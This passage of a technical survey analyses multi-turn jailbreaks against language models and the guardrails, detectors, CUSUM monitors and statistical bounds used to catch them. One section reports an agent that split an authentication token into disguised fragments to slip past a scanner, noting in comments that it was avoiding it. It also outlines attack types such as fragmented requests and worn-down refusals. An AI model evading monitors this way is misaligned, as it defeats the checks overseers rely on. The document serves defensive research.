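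An and colleagues draw attention to Claude, which failed in 44.2% of four-turn conversations with the guardrail and 33.7% of single requests without it. The guardrail lowered Claude's failure rate by about the same amount in both formats, 9.9 points for single requests and 9.3 for conversations, so this comparison doesn't show that conversation cancels the guardrail. For GPT, the reductions were 25.6 and 27.9 points. Only Qwen lost much of the benefit, with a reduction of 39.5 points for single requests and 21.0 for conversations, and An and colleagues interpret their results the same way. The 10.5-point gap between Claude's 44.2% and 33.7% failure rates is also uncertain. With 86 conversations and 172 single requests, its 95% margin of error is about 13 points if the outcomes are independent.

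The instruction stays in the prompt, and the agent reads it with the entire conversation. The study therefore measures how well an instruction keeps working over several turns. A separate filter that checks only the latest message could do better or worse.

An and colleagues also compared requests that state the harmful goal with ones that disguise it as a routine chore. With the guardrail, disguised requests succeeded more often in every model, but the differences were small. Qwen had eight more successes out of 86, and each of the other models had three more. This fits the suggestion that the guardrail works best when the user names the harm, though a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

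### When no single step breaks the rule

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a clear case of a violation spread over several steps, which occurred during internal testing of an agent. The agent was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the complete token. The agent wrote in its comments that it was avoiding the scanner.

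OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The size of the improvement is unknown because OpenAI gives no counts and the agent did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

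*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra and Naik, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to reveal an employee's home address but, over ten turns, discloses the person's employer, neighbourhood, commuting time and appearance. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, but together they would help a stranger find the person.

Suppose a rule forbids revealing four facts together, and a conversation reveals them one at a time, at turns 2, 5, 8 and 10. If the event is the first reply that breaks the rule on its own, it never happens, and the survival curve for such conversations stays at 100%. Detecting the violation requires a judge that scores the whole history so far, which would place the event at turn 10. Someone also has to write a rule about combinations, which is harder than listing forbidden replies. Reasonable people will disagree about whether three of the facts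 are already too many.

### Conversational risk accumulation

In the July 2026 version of the paper, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define "conversational risk accumulation" by three conditions:

- The conversation as a whole violates the policy.
- Every turn, scored alone, stays below an alarm threshold τ.
- Some score that uses the history reaches its own threshold θ.

The middle condition makes the definition depend on the filter, so the same conversation can count as accumulation with a weak filter and stop counting when the operator installs a better one. The April version by Mishra and Naik was stricter because it required that no check on single turns could detect the failure.

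The last condition is a bigger problem. As written, it excludes nothing, because a score that raises an alarm in every conversation satisfies it. Limiting false alarms would make it exclude any violation that no detector can find, so a high detection rate on the remaining conversations would partly follow from the definition. It would be simpler to define the failure by the first two conditions and measure separately how often a detector finds it.

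Mishra and colleagues propose three signals for such a detector. The first, semantic drift from an anchor, is one minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of the user's initial purpose and that of a summary of the conversation so far. Unlike the cumulative drift in the study of wrong answers, this distance can fall again if the conversation returns to its original subject.

Another signal tracks how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation. Every fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The score is the disclosed weight divided by the maximum weight, multiplied by the square of the share of possible facts disclosed. If a person has six equally sensitive attributes, disclosing three gives 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, disclosing five gives 0.58, and disclosing all six gives 1. Late disclosures therefore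 raise the score much more than early ones, which suits the example of the employee's address.

The remaining signal measures growing compliance as the downward slope of refusals over a window of about six turns. Five refusals followed by one compliant reply give a score of 0.14, and three refusals followed by three compliant replies give 0.26. A model that complied all along scores zero because its behavior has not changed, so the signal misses it.

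The simplest detector adds the three signals with fixed weights. CRA-Net, a small neural network, learns how to combine them with other features, such as reply length and turn number. A variant called CRA-Net DA also learns to ignore the type of attack in a conversation, which is meant to make it rely less on details specific to each type.

### How well the detectors did

To test them, Mishra and colleagues generated 600 harmful conversations and 600 harmless ones on matching topics, each with eight user turns. The fixed length prevents a detector from succeeding just by counting turns. The harmful conversations used three types of attack: splitting a forbidden request into fragments, wearing down refusals, and collecting facts about a person. The first edition of the benchmark built the conversations from a small set of templates. For the second, GPT-4o mini wrote eight paraphrases of each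 template.

The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate below is the share of harmless conversations that a detector flags at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of harmful ones in separate validation data.

| Detector | AUROC, templates | AUROC, paraphrases | False alarms, paraphrases |
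|---|---|---|---|
| Drift from the anchor only | 0.553 | 0.616 | 70.8% |
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini reading the transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

The drift detector that Mishra and colleagues call "turn-only" already uses some history, because it compares the conversation with its beginning. They did not test an ordinary moderation filter on single messages, so their results do not establish the paper's central claim that such filters miss these conversations. A later extension includes five types of attack, one of which places a single harmful request among long harmless ones. An ordinary filter might well catch that request, and the conversation would then not meet the paper's own definition.

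CRA-Net's drop from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests that it had partly learned the templates. The paraphrases reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the sentences in the training and test conversations come from the same pool. A stricter test would keep some templates, with all their paraphrases, out of the training data.

The conversations that collect facts about a person are also flawed, because the harmful ones ask about fictional people while the harmless ones ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. With the original templates, the drift score has an AUROC of exactly 0 on this type, so every harmless conversation scored higher than every harmful one, and reversing the score would separate them perfectly. CRA-Net scored 1.000 on these conversations, but it may have learned to distinguish fictional people from historical ones instead of recognising the accumulation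 of private facts.

Detection also works poorly on unfamiliar attacks. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on four types of attack and tested it on the fifth, the average AUROC was 0.628. For fragmented requests, the AUROC was 0.339, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that the detector is not a general guardrail for new types of attack.

### False alarms on real conversations

The paper's recommended setting for CRA-Net DA comes from the version with five types of attack. With a threshold of 0.492, the detector reportedly catches every harmful test conversation and flags none of 1,000 real chats from ShareGPT. But the paper also reports that a lower threshold of 0.476 catches only 90% of the harmful conversations. A higher threshold cannot catch more of them, so at least one figure is wrong unless the two come from different training runs.

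At the lower threshold, the detector flags all 1,000 real ShareGPT conversations. If both false-alarm figures are correct, these conversations all score between 0.476 and 0.492, and a tiny shift in the scores could change the false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Mishra and colleagues also chose the threshold on the same 1,000 conversations, so they need to check it on new ones.

Another test used human-written three-turn attacks from CoSafe, an older collection, and harmless three-turn conversations from ShareGPT. CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.919 without training on either source. But with the threshold from the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations. The AUROC may also be too high, because all the attacks come from one source and all the harmless conversations from the other. Reply length is one of CRA-Net's inputs, so if it differs between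 the sources, the network can partly tell the sources apart without recognising an attack.

Mishra and colleagues point out that CoSafe on its own is even less suitable for testing these detectors. All 750 of its gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting turns is enough to get a perfect AUROC of 1. When they compared the attacks with 132 harmless conversations of the same length, the AUROC of the weighted sum of signals fell to 0.083. The harmless users changed the subject more than the attackers did. For example, someone who asks about a recipe and then a tax form drifts further than someone who pursues one forbidden goal.

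### Reading the whole conversation

Many existing safety classifiers can already read a conversation's history, so not all deployed guardrails are snapshot guardrails. On the benchmark with five types of attack, Mishra and colleagues gave full transcripts to small versions of two such classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Without having trained on the benchmark, they reached AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.992. On human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 but Llama Guard fell to 0.695, so access to the history helps only if the classifier can interpret it.

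These results strongly support trying an existing classifier on the full transcript before building a special detector. They do not show how much the history contributes. To measure that, a tester could run the same classifier on the latest exchange alone and on the whole transcript, set both versions to the same false-alarm rate per conversation, and compare how many violations each catches and at which turn.

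Longer input takes more computation. If all turns have the same length, checking the full transcript after each of 100 turns means reading 5,050 turns of text, compared with 100 when each turn is checked alone. Checking the transcript after every fifth turn reduces this to 1,050 but can delay detection by up to four turns. A guard model can also store its calculations for the earlier text, which saves time but uses memory.

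Calculating CRA-Net's three signals removes much of its speed advantage. The network itself takes only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but the signals take 73 milliseconds per turn at that length, compared with 84 milliseconds for Llama Guard to read the entire transcript. By 128 turns, the signals take 1.7 seconds per turn, because the program recalculates them over the whole conversation each time. Limiting how much of the conversation it uses would help, but Mishra and colleagues note that a short window can miss a person who appears at turn 5 and again at turn 45.

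### The cost to innocent users

A guardrail that takes earlier messages into account can also wrongly flag a user because of a harmless one. Mishra and Naik expect false alarms from the drift signal when people explore several topics, and from the information signal in medical consultations, where a patient has to disclose one fact after another. The compliance signal can rise for legitimate reasons too, for example when new information shows that a user has permission to see restricted material.

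Serious cases are rare, so even a check with a low false-alarm rate can flag more people wrongly than correctly. According to heise, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. Suppose a check finds all of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 700 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly, or about 14 false alarms for each real case. Closing all those conversations would be hard to justify, but replying more carefully might be acceptable.

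OpenAI has chosen the milder response for conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. A check limited to one conversation misses those signs when a user starts a new chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. With this context, ChatGPT may calm the situation, refuse to give a dangerous detail or direct the person to help.

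In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the remaining risk is unknown. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them. These results are somewhat reassuring, but an average over everyday chats can hide harm to the few people whose summary is wrong. A better test would measure how often, and for how long, the system refuses reasonable requests from harmless users it has flagged.

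## Turning a survival model into a live monitor

A survival model fitted to finished transcripts can also score a conversation still in progress. After each turn, it estimates the chance of a failure within the next few turns, so an operator can step in beforehand.

### The chance of failure in the next k turns

If a conversation has reached the end of turn t without a failure, the chance that it fails within the next k turns is

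1 − S(t + k) / S(t)

This is the conditional failure probability. Dividing by S(t) excludes the risk from turns already completed without a violation. In the earlier life table, S(2) = 0.836 and S(4) = 0.678, so a conversation with no violation through turn 2 has a 1 − 0.678/0.836 = 19% chance of one at turn 3 or 4. The hazards give the same answer, because turns 3 and 4 each have a hazard of 10% and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

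The life table gives every conversation the same 19%. To distinguish between conversations, a monitor needs a regression model, and it repeats these steps after each turn:

1. Update the features with the latest message and reply.
2. Recalculate the survival curve and the conditional failure probability.
3. Compare the probability with a threshold.
4. Act if it is above the threshold, and otherwise wait for the next turn.

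The action can be a closer review by a slower judge, a clarifying question to the user, or a handover to a person. Mishra and colleagues also suggest a warning, an audit log, or a switch to a stricter policy.

The threshold should depend on what the action costs. Suppose a review costs $2, a violation costs $100, and a review prevents half of the violations that would otherwise occur. A review then pays for itself when the chance of a violation is above 4%, because at 4% it saves 0.04 × 0.5 × $100 = $2 on average.

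The monitor's score for a turn may use only information available at that turn, as with the covariates of any survival regression. This excludes the user's later messages and a judge's verdict on the finished transcript. An easy check is to run the monitor on the transcript up to turn 3 and then on the full transcript. If the score for turn 3 changes, the monitor is using information from later turns.

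Features that change from turn to turn also make S(t + 2) hard to estimate, because it depends on messages the user has not sent yet. The analyst can assume the features keep their current values, which is simple but wrong for a user who is escalating. It is usually better to fit a separate model that predicts failure within the next two turns from the features at turn t. Because this model is fitted to past conversations, its predictions reflect how such features tend to develop.

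### The monitor in the nine-model study

Li and colleagues built a monitor of this kind from their accelerated failure time model. It calculates the probability of a wrong answer within the next two rounds and raises an alert when this exceeds a threshold. On the 140 test conversations, they compared it with a simple rule that raises an alert when topic drift is high.

| | Survival monitor | Drift threshold |
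|---|---|---|
| Alert before failure, 88 failing conversations | 76% | 62% |
| Alert in the 52 conversations that never failed | 19% | 32% |
| Average round of first alert, failing conversations | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The survival monitor caught about 12 more failures and raised false alarms in about seven fewer conversations. Its median lead time on the failures it caught was two rounds. But with only 52 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 19% runs from about 11% to 32%.

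The results may also overstate the monitor's performance. Li and colleagues do not explain whether the monitor recalculated the model's whole-conversation summaries using only the rounds so far. If it did not, its alerts depended partly on messages the user had not yet sent.

### Most alerts are false when failures are rare

In this test set, the monitor flagged 67 failing conversations and 10 others, so 87% of the conversations it flagged failed. But 63% of all conversations in the set failed. Out of 10,000 conversations in a service where 1% fail, the same monitor would flag 76 of the 100 that fail and 1,881 of the other 9,900, so only about 4% of the flagged conversations would fail.

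| Share of conversations that fail | Correct alerts, survival monitor | Correct alerts, drift threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (test set) | 87% | 76% |
| 10% | 31% | 18% |
| 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

When 1% of conversations fail, the monitor can flag only about 0.8% of the safe ones if half of its alerts are to be correct. Li and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the training data. F1 balances the share of alerts that are correct against the share of failures caught. That threshold suits the mix of conversations in the training data and is probably much too low for a service where failures are rare.

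*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the same effect on agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one when 2% of runs were under attack and the threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 11.7% when all the safe runs in the test were ordinary to 3.9% when they were all hard cases.

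A monitor with many false alerts can still be useful if the first response to an alert takes few resources. Suppose the 1,957 flagged conversations go to a slower judge that confirms 90% of the real cases and 2% of the others. It would pass about 68 real cases and 38 false ones to a person, so 64% of the conversations that person reviews would be real cases. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the monitor's.

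### Adding up weak signals with CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a monitoring method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954 to detect a lasting change in a series of measurements. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to jailbreaks.

Their system gives each turn a risk score r between 0 and 1 and converts it to log-odds, log[r / (1 − r)]. It then subtracts a baseline κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and adds the difference to a running total:

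Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log-oddsₜ − κ), with G₀ = 0

The total, G, cannot fall below zero, so an attacker cannot use a long harmless opening to offset risky turns later. The system raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. In this invented example, the baseline is −2.20, which corresponds to a risk score of 10%, and the alarm threshold is 3.

| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | Minus baseline | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
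| 1 | 6% | −2.75 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | −1.39 | +0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7% | −2.59 | −0.39 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 30% | −0.85 | +1.35 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 40% | −0.41 | +1.79 | 3.56 |

The alarm comes at turn 5, although no single score reaches 50%. A single score of 40% would raise G from zero to only 1.79, and four turns at 6% would bring it back to zero. G was last zero at turn 1, so the change probably began at turn 2. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) explains this way of estimating when a change began.

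CUSUM measures evidence that the conversation has changed, while a hazard is the chance that the model fails at the next turn, so the two can differ widely. If a user switches to an attack and the model reliably refuses, G may climb far above the threshold while the hazard stays close to zero. Conversely, if a conversation has a true hazard of 15% at every turn and the risk scores are accurate, a survival monitor would immediately give a 28% chance of failure within two turns. G would grow by only 0.46 per turn and reach the threshold at turn 7, after 62% of such conversations had failed.

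If the baseline κ is exactly the average log-odds for harmless conversations, chance variation will slowly push G upwards, because G cannot go below zero. Suppose the log-odds vary independently from turn to turn with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. By a standard approximation, the first false alarm in a harmless conversation then comes at about turn 17 on average. Subtracting a further 0.5 at each turn delays it to about turn 119 but also makes real attacks slower to detect.

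CUSUM also fails if attacks do not raise the scores. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested another CUSUM monitor, which caught 12% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of clean conversations.

### How well SafeDream works

SafeDream takes its risk scores from the internal activations of the model it protects, Qwen2.5-7B, before the model writes its reply. When G is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream also simulates eight attacks and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long. It raises an early alarm if the simulated attacks push G much higher than the harmless continuations do. This step makes SafeDream more of a forecasting method than an ordinary CUSUM is.

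Yan and colleagues tested the monitor on three collections of multi-turn attacks. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. The lead is the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. A reply counts as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flag it.

| Test set | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average lead |
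|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

On XGuard-Train, the best of the eight other methods had an average lead of 0.38 turns. WildGuard, a classifier that checks each turn separately, had a lead of −0.53, so it usually reacted after the first harmful reply. Because SafeDream scores a turn before the model replies, even a lead of zero is enough to block the harmful reply. The extra turn allows a milder response, such as a clarifying question.

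This lead depends heavily on the definition of a harmful reply. If one classifier's flag is enough, SafeDream's average lead on XGuard-Train drops from 1.11 to −1.53 turns, so its alarm typically comes after the first flagged reply. If all three classifiers have to agree, the lead is 1.54 turns. Some replies that only one classifier flags are presumably false positives, but others may contain part of the forbidden content. SafeDream had a longer lead than the other methods under every definition.

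CUSUM's contribution is less clear. Without it, the system caught more attacks (93.8%) and had a longer lead (1.49 turns), but it flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations instead of 7.9%. Raising the alarm threshold instead of using CUSUM might have produced a similar trade-off. Yan and colleagues would have to compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate to settle this.

If 1% of conversations were attacks, about 10% of SafeDream's alarms on data like XGuard-Train would be correct. The system also needs access to the model's activations, so only the developer could run it on most commercial models. Yan and colleagues tested only one model and warn that new kinds of attack may require retraining.

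### Detectors that read the conversation so far

Other detectors learn directly from the text of a conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) first converts each message into a numerical summary. A second, smaller network then reads the summaries in order and can look back at individual words when needed. This takes much less computation than comparing every word with every other word in the conversation.

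On 14,038 test conversations, 41.7% of them jailbreaks, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. If 1% of conversations were jailbreaks, about a quarter of the detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 95.9% in the test set.

Hu and colleagues define a risk score for each partial conversation and an early alert at the first score above a threshold, but they report results only for conversations with just the final reply removed. The detector's input still includes any harmful content the model gave earlier, so a high score may reflect a violation that has already happened. Running the detector after every turn would also raise the 2.8% false-alarm rate, to about 13% over five checks if their errors were independent.

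Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) do test short openings in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They represent each message as a point in an embedding space and measure the shape of the path through these points, for example its length and how often it turns back. Their data are 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, with a limit of eight turns per attack. Of these attacks, 69.6% succeeded.

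Ozmen and Majumdar show that simple classifiers given full conversations separated successful from failed attacks almost perfectly (AUROC 0.991), mostly because the two differ in length. An attack stops when it succeeds, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack runs for all eight. When they used only the first six turns of attacks that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to 0.65–0.70. Only about 30% of the attacks that the classifiers predicted would succeed did so, compared with 22% of all attacks in this group.

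The AUROC from the first two turns alone was 0.61, while Llama Guard 4 was no better than chance at 0.49. The path therefore seems to contain a weak early signal, but the test does not show how well a live monitor would work. It covers only conversations that lasted until turn 6, and nobody can tell at turn 2 which ones will. Roughly 4,600 of about 5,240 successful attacks succeeded before turn 6, so the test leaves out 88% of the failures a monitor should predict. It also contains no ordinary conversations, so it cannot measure false alarms on harmless users.

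A survival design would keep the early failures. At every turn, it would include all attacks still in progress and predict which ones succeed within the next two turns. The conversations compared at each turn would then have the same length, so the classifier could not use length to identify the failures.

### Counting false alarms and lead time

A monitor makes a decision at every turn, and a false alarm at any turn interrupts the user's conversation. Evaluations should therefore report the share of safe conversations with at least one false alarm.

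*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) counts false alarms this way. When its detector scored only the user's current message, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations at some point. When it also used the user's earlier messages, it flagged 22%, and the share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%.

It is possible to choose the threshold for a whole conversation directly. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, run a monitor on a set of safe conversations that it has not seen before and count how many it flags at any turn. For n safe conversations and f false alarms, they choose the most sensitive threshold for which

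(f + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For a limit of 1% and 999 safe conversations, the monitor may flag at most nine. With fewer than 99, no threshold can meet the condition. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, provided that later conversations come from the same distribution. Longer conversations would break this assumption, since they give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm.

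Schirmer and colleagues applied the method to human attempts to elicit harmful replies, with Llama Guard scoring the conversation after each turn. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitor caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. The method limits how often a monitor flags safe conversations, but it cannot improve a weak signal. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites an earlier study of agent monitors, which found that strong ranking (a high AUROC) does not guarantee useful first alerts when false alarms must be rare.

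A summary of lead time has to count the failures that a monitor misses. In the study by Li and colleagues, the median lead of two rounds applies only to the 67 failures with an alert. At least 34 of those had a lead of two rounds or more, which is 39% of all 88 failures. A report should give the share of all failures flagged at least one turn ahead, at least two turns ahead and so on, because a filter can block the next reply at once, but a person may need several turns to take over.

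### Checking the monitor after launch

A monitor is well calibrated if about 20% of the conversations it gives a 20% chance of failure do fail within the stated number of turns. If only 30 out of 500 such conversations fail, the actual rate is 6%, and the monitor overstates the risk by a factor of about three. If it still ranks conversations well, the operator can re-estimate the constants αₜ in the regression model from recent data and leave the effects of the features unchanged.

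The same threshold can flag different shares of messages even in two collections of ordinary chats. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of messages from WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. An operator who expected the WildChat rate would have 2 to 3.6 times as many messages to review as planned.

An operator needs a random sample to find the failures that a monitor misses, as with a judge. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations with an AI, clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from all those in use, whether or not the safety classifier had flagged them.

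### When alerts change the training data

Once an operator acts on alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without intervention. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain a warning sign, and 300 of them would fail if nobody intervened. The monitor flags 900, and a person takes over each one in time to prevent a failure. Of the other 100, 30 fail. The log now shows a failure rate of 3%, when the rate without intervention would have been 30%.

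An analyst who counts the 900 as safe will train the next version to assign the warning sign a risk of only 3%, because the previous version prevented most of the failures. With an alert threshold of 20%, the new monitor won't flag the sign, and the failure rate will return to 30%.

Treating the 900 conversations as censored at the hand-over avoids this mistake and gives an estimate of 30%. But that estimate is right only if the 100 unflagged conversations were otherwise similar to the 900. They were probably less risky, since the monitor did not flag them, so the estimate is probably too low.

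A more reliable solution is to take no action on a small random share of alerts. If the operator leaves 5% of flagged conversations alone, each one gets a weight of 20 in the next training set. If a violation could cause serious harm, the model can still generate the reply for a judge to label, and the system can withhold it from the user if it breaks the policy.

The same random sample shows whether the intervention works. If 30% of the flagged conversations fail when left alone and 20% fail after a clarifying question, the question prevents a third of those failures. Li and colleagues tested their monitor only on recorded conversations, so nobody knows how many of the 67 predicted failures a clarifying question or a hand-over would have prevented.

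## Bounds on the time to failure when testing is limited

When a test finds no violation, the Kaplan–Meier curve stays at 100% and Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of zero. The true risk may still be well above zero, but the tester can calculate the highest risk at which finding no violation would still be plausible.

### No violations in 300 conversations

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent conversations of 20 turns each and finds no violation. If the risk of a violation within 20 turns is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when r is 0.99% and smaller for any higher risk, so 0.99% is the 95% upper bound on the 20-turn risk. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of conversations and gives 1%.

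This bound holds however the hazard changes within the 20 turns, but it requires the 300 conversations to be independent. If the tester ran 30 requests ten times each, and all ten runs of a request always end the same way, there are only 30 independent observations and the bound is 9.5%. Resampling whole requests cannot reveal this problem, because every resample also contains no failures.

If the judge misses one violation in five, the bound rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. A single confirmed violation among the 300 conversations would raise the 0.99% bound to about 1.6%.

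Showing that a risk is low takes many conversations. A bound of 1% requires 299 conversations without a failure, a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a bound of 0.01% requires almost 30,000.

### From 20 turns to 100

The 300 conversations contain 6,000 turns. If each turn is an independent trial with the same hazard, the 95% upper bound on the hazard is 0.05% per turn, and the corresponding bound on the probability of failure within 100 turns is 4.9%.

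For 20 turns, the pooled calculation gives 0.99%, the same as before, so pooling adds no information about the turns the tester observed. The result for 100 turns is weaker because it assumes that the hazard in turns 21 to 100 is no higher than in the first 20, and the test contains no data on those later turns.

A model with no risk in the first 20 turns and a hazard of 1% per turn afterwards would pass this test every time, but its risk of failure over 100 turns is 55%. Without an assumption about the later turns, the only valid upper bound on the risk of failure by turn 100 is 100%. OpenAI has warned that safeguards may degrade in long chats, which is a good reason not to assume a constant hazard.

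The tester could instead use the 6,000 turns for 60 conversations of 100 turns. If all 60 are clean, the bound on the 100-turn risk is again 4.9%, without any assumption about the hazard, but the bound for 20 turns also rises to 4.9%. The model also has to process almost five times as much text, because it rereads a longer history.

If long tests are impossible, a report can at least show how much the 100-turn risk depends on the hazard assumed after turn 20. The risk could be as high as 12.2% if that hazard is up to three times the earlier bound, and 33.6% if it is up to ten times the bound.

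### Conformal lower bounds

These bounds describe a whole population of conversations. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate predictions on past cases, can give each new prompt its own lower bound L, so that the first failure comes at response L or later with probability at least 1 − α. If α is 10% and L is 50, there is at least a 90% chance that the first 49 responses are all safe.

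The simplest bound uses only the ranks of the failure times. Suppose a tester knows the failure times of 99 prompts, and a new prompt comes from the same source. If we sort all 100 prompts by failure time, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank. Let L be the tenth-shortest of the 99 known times. The new prompt fails before L only if it is among the ten quickest to fail, which has a probability of at most 10%.

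This argument holds for a hazard of any shape, but it gives every prompt the same L. It also requires complete failure times, which a tester rarely has when failures are uncommon. Davidov and colleagues address both problems.

### Time to unsafe sampling

In their study, the event is the first unsafe response when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. If each response is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the failure time T has a geometric distribution:

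Pr(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L − 1)

For a prompt with p = 0.1%, the largest lower bound L on the time to failure that holds with 90% probability is 106 responses. For a prompt with p = one in a million, it is about 105,000. A tester who generates ten responses has a 1% chance of seeing a failure in the first case and a 0.001% chance in the second, so both prompts will usually look safe.

The method works as follows:

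1. Generate many responses to a set of training prompts and fit a regression model that predicts quantiles of the failure time. The 10% quantile for a prompt is the time by which it has a 10% chance of having failed.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, choose a maximum number of responses, C. Generate responses until one is unsafe or C is reached.
3. For each quantile level, estimate how often calibration prompts fail before their predicted quantile. This is the miscoverage rate.
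4. Choose the highest level for which the estimated rate, there and at every lower level, is at most α. For a new prompt, L is the predicted quantile at that level.

A new prompt then needs only one call to the regression model and no test responses. The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy, although a bad model produces less useful bounds. The guarantee also holds when the responses to one prompt depend on each other, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution.

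Step 3 uses only the prompts whose C reaches the predicted quantile, and weights each by the inverse of its probability of being included, as with censored conversations. Suppose 100 prompts have a predicted quantile of 10 responses, and the tester checks them all. Another 100 have a predicted quantile of 200, and the tester checks a random quarter of them, so each checked prompt has a weight of 4. If 12 prompts in the first group and 2 of the 25 checked in the second fail before their predicted quantile, the estimated miscoverage rate is (12 + 2 × 4) / 200 = 10%. These checks take at most 6,000 responses, compared with 21,000 for checking every prompt.

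### Why the tester has to set the limit first

The limit C may depend on the prompt but not on the responses. Suppose 100 similar prompts each have a predicted quantile of 100 responses. After ten responses, none has failed, but 20 have produced a borderline response. If the tester continued with all 100 prompts, 8 of these 20 and 2 of the other 80 would fail before response 100, so the true miscoverage rate is 10%.

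To save money, the tester continues only with the 20 borderline prompts. Since a fifth of the prompts reach the quantile, each has a weight of 5, and the estimate is 8 × 5 / 100 = 40%. If the tester drops the borderline prompts instead, the estimate is 2 × 1.25 / 100 = 2.5%, and the resulting bounds will overstate the number of safe responses. Both weights are wrong because they don't account for the borderline responses that determined which prompts continued.

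Davidov and colleagues avoid this by setting every C before they generate any responses. They can still stop at the first unsafe response, because that response is the event.

### Naive and optimized budgets

The naive method draws C from a geometric distribution, independently of the prompt. With an average budget of 100 responses per prompt, only 0.7% of the limits reach 500. Each prompt whose limit reaches 500 has a weight of about 150, so one failure can change the estimate drastically.

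The optimized method uses only two values of C. With probability π, it runs the prompt up to its predicted quantile, and otherwise it skips the prompt. Stopping earlier would not show whether the prompt fails before its quantile, and continuing past the quantile would waste responses. The method chooses the probabilities that minimize the average weight, 1/π, within the total budget.

The solution makes π proportional to one over the square root of the quantile, as long as no probability exceeds 1. Suppose half the prompts have a quantile of 25, the other half have a quantile of 400, and the average budget is 50. The method runs 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, for an average weight of 3.1. A simpler rule that gives every prompt the same expected budget would run all of the first group and 12.5% of the second, for an average weight of 4.5. It would also leave a quarter of the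 total budget unused, because prompts in the first group can use only 25 of their 50.

Davidov and colleagues also cap the quantiles at a maximum M, which limits the largest weight, γ. Their theorem guarantees, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, a coverage of at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n]

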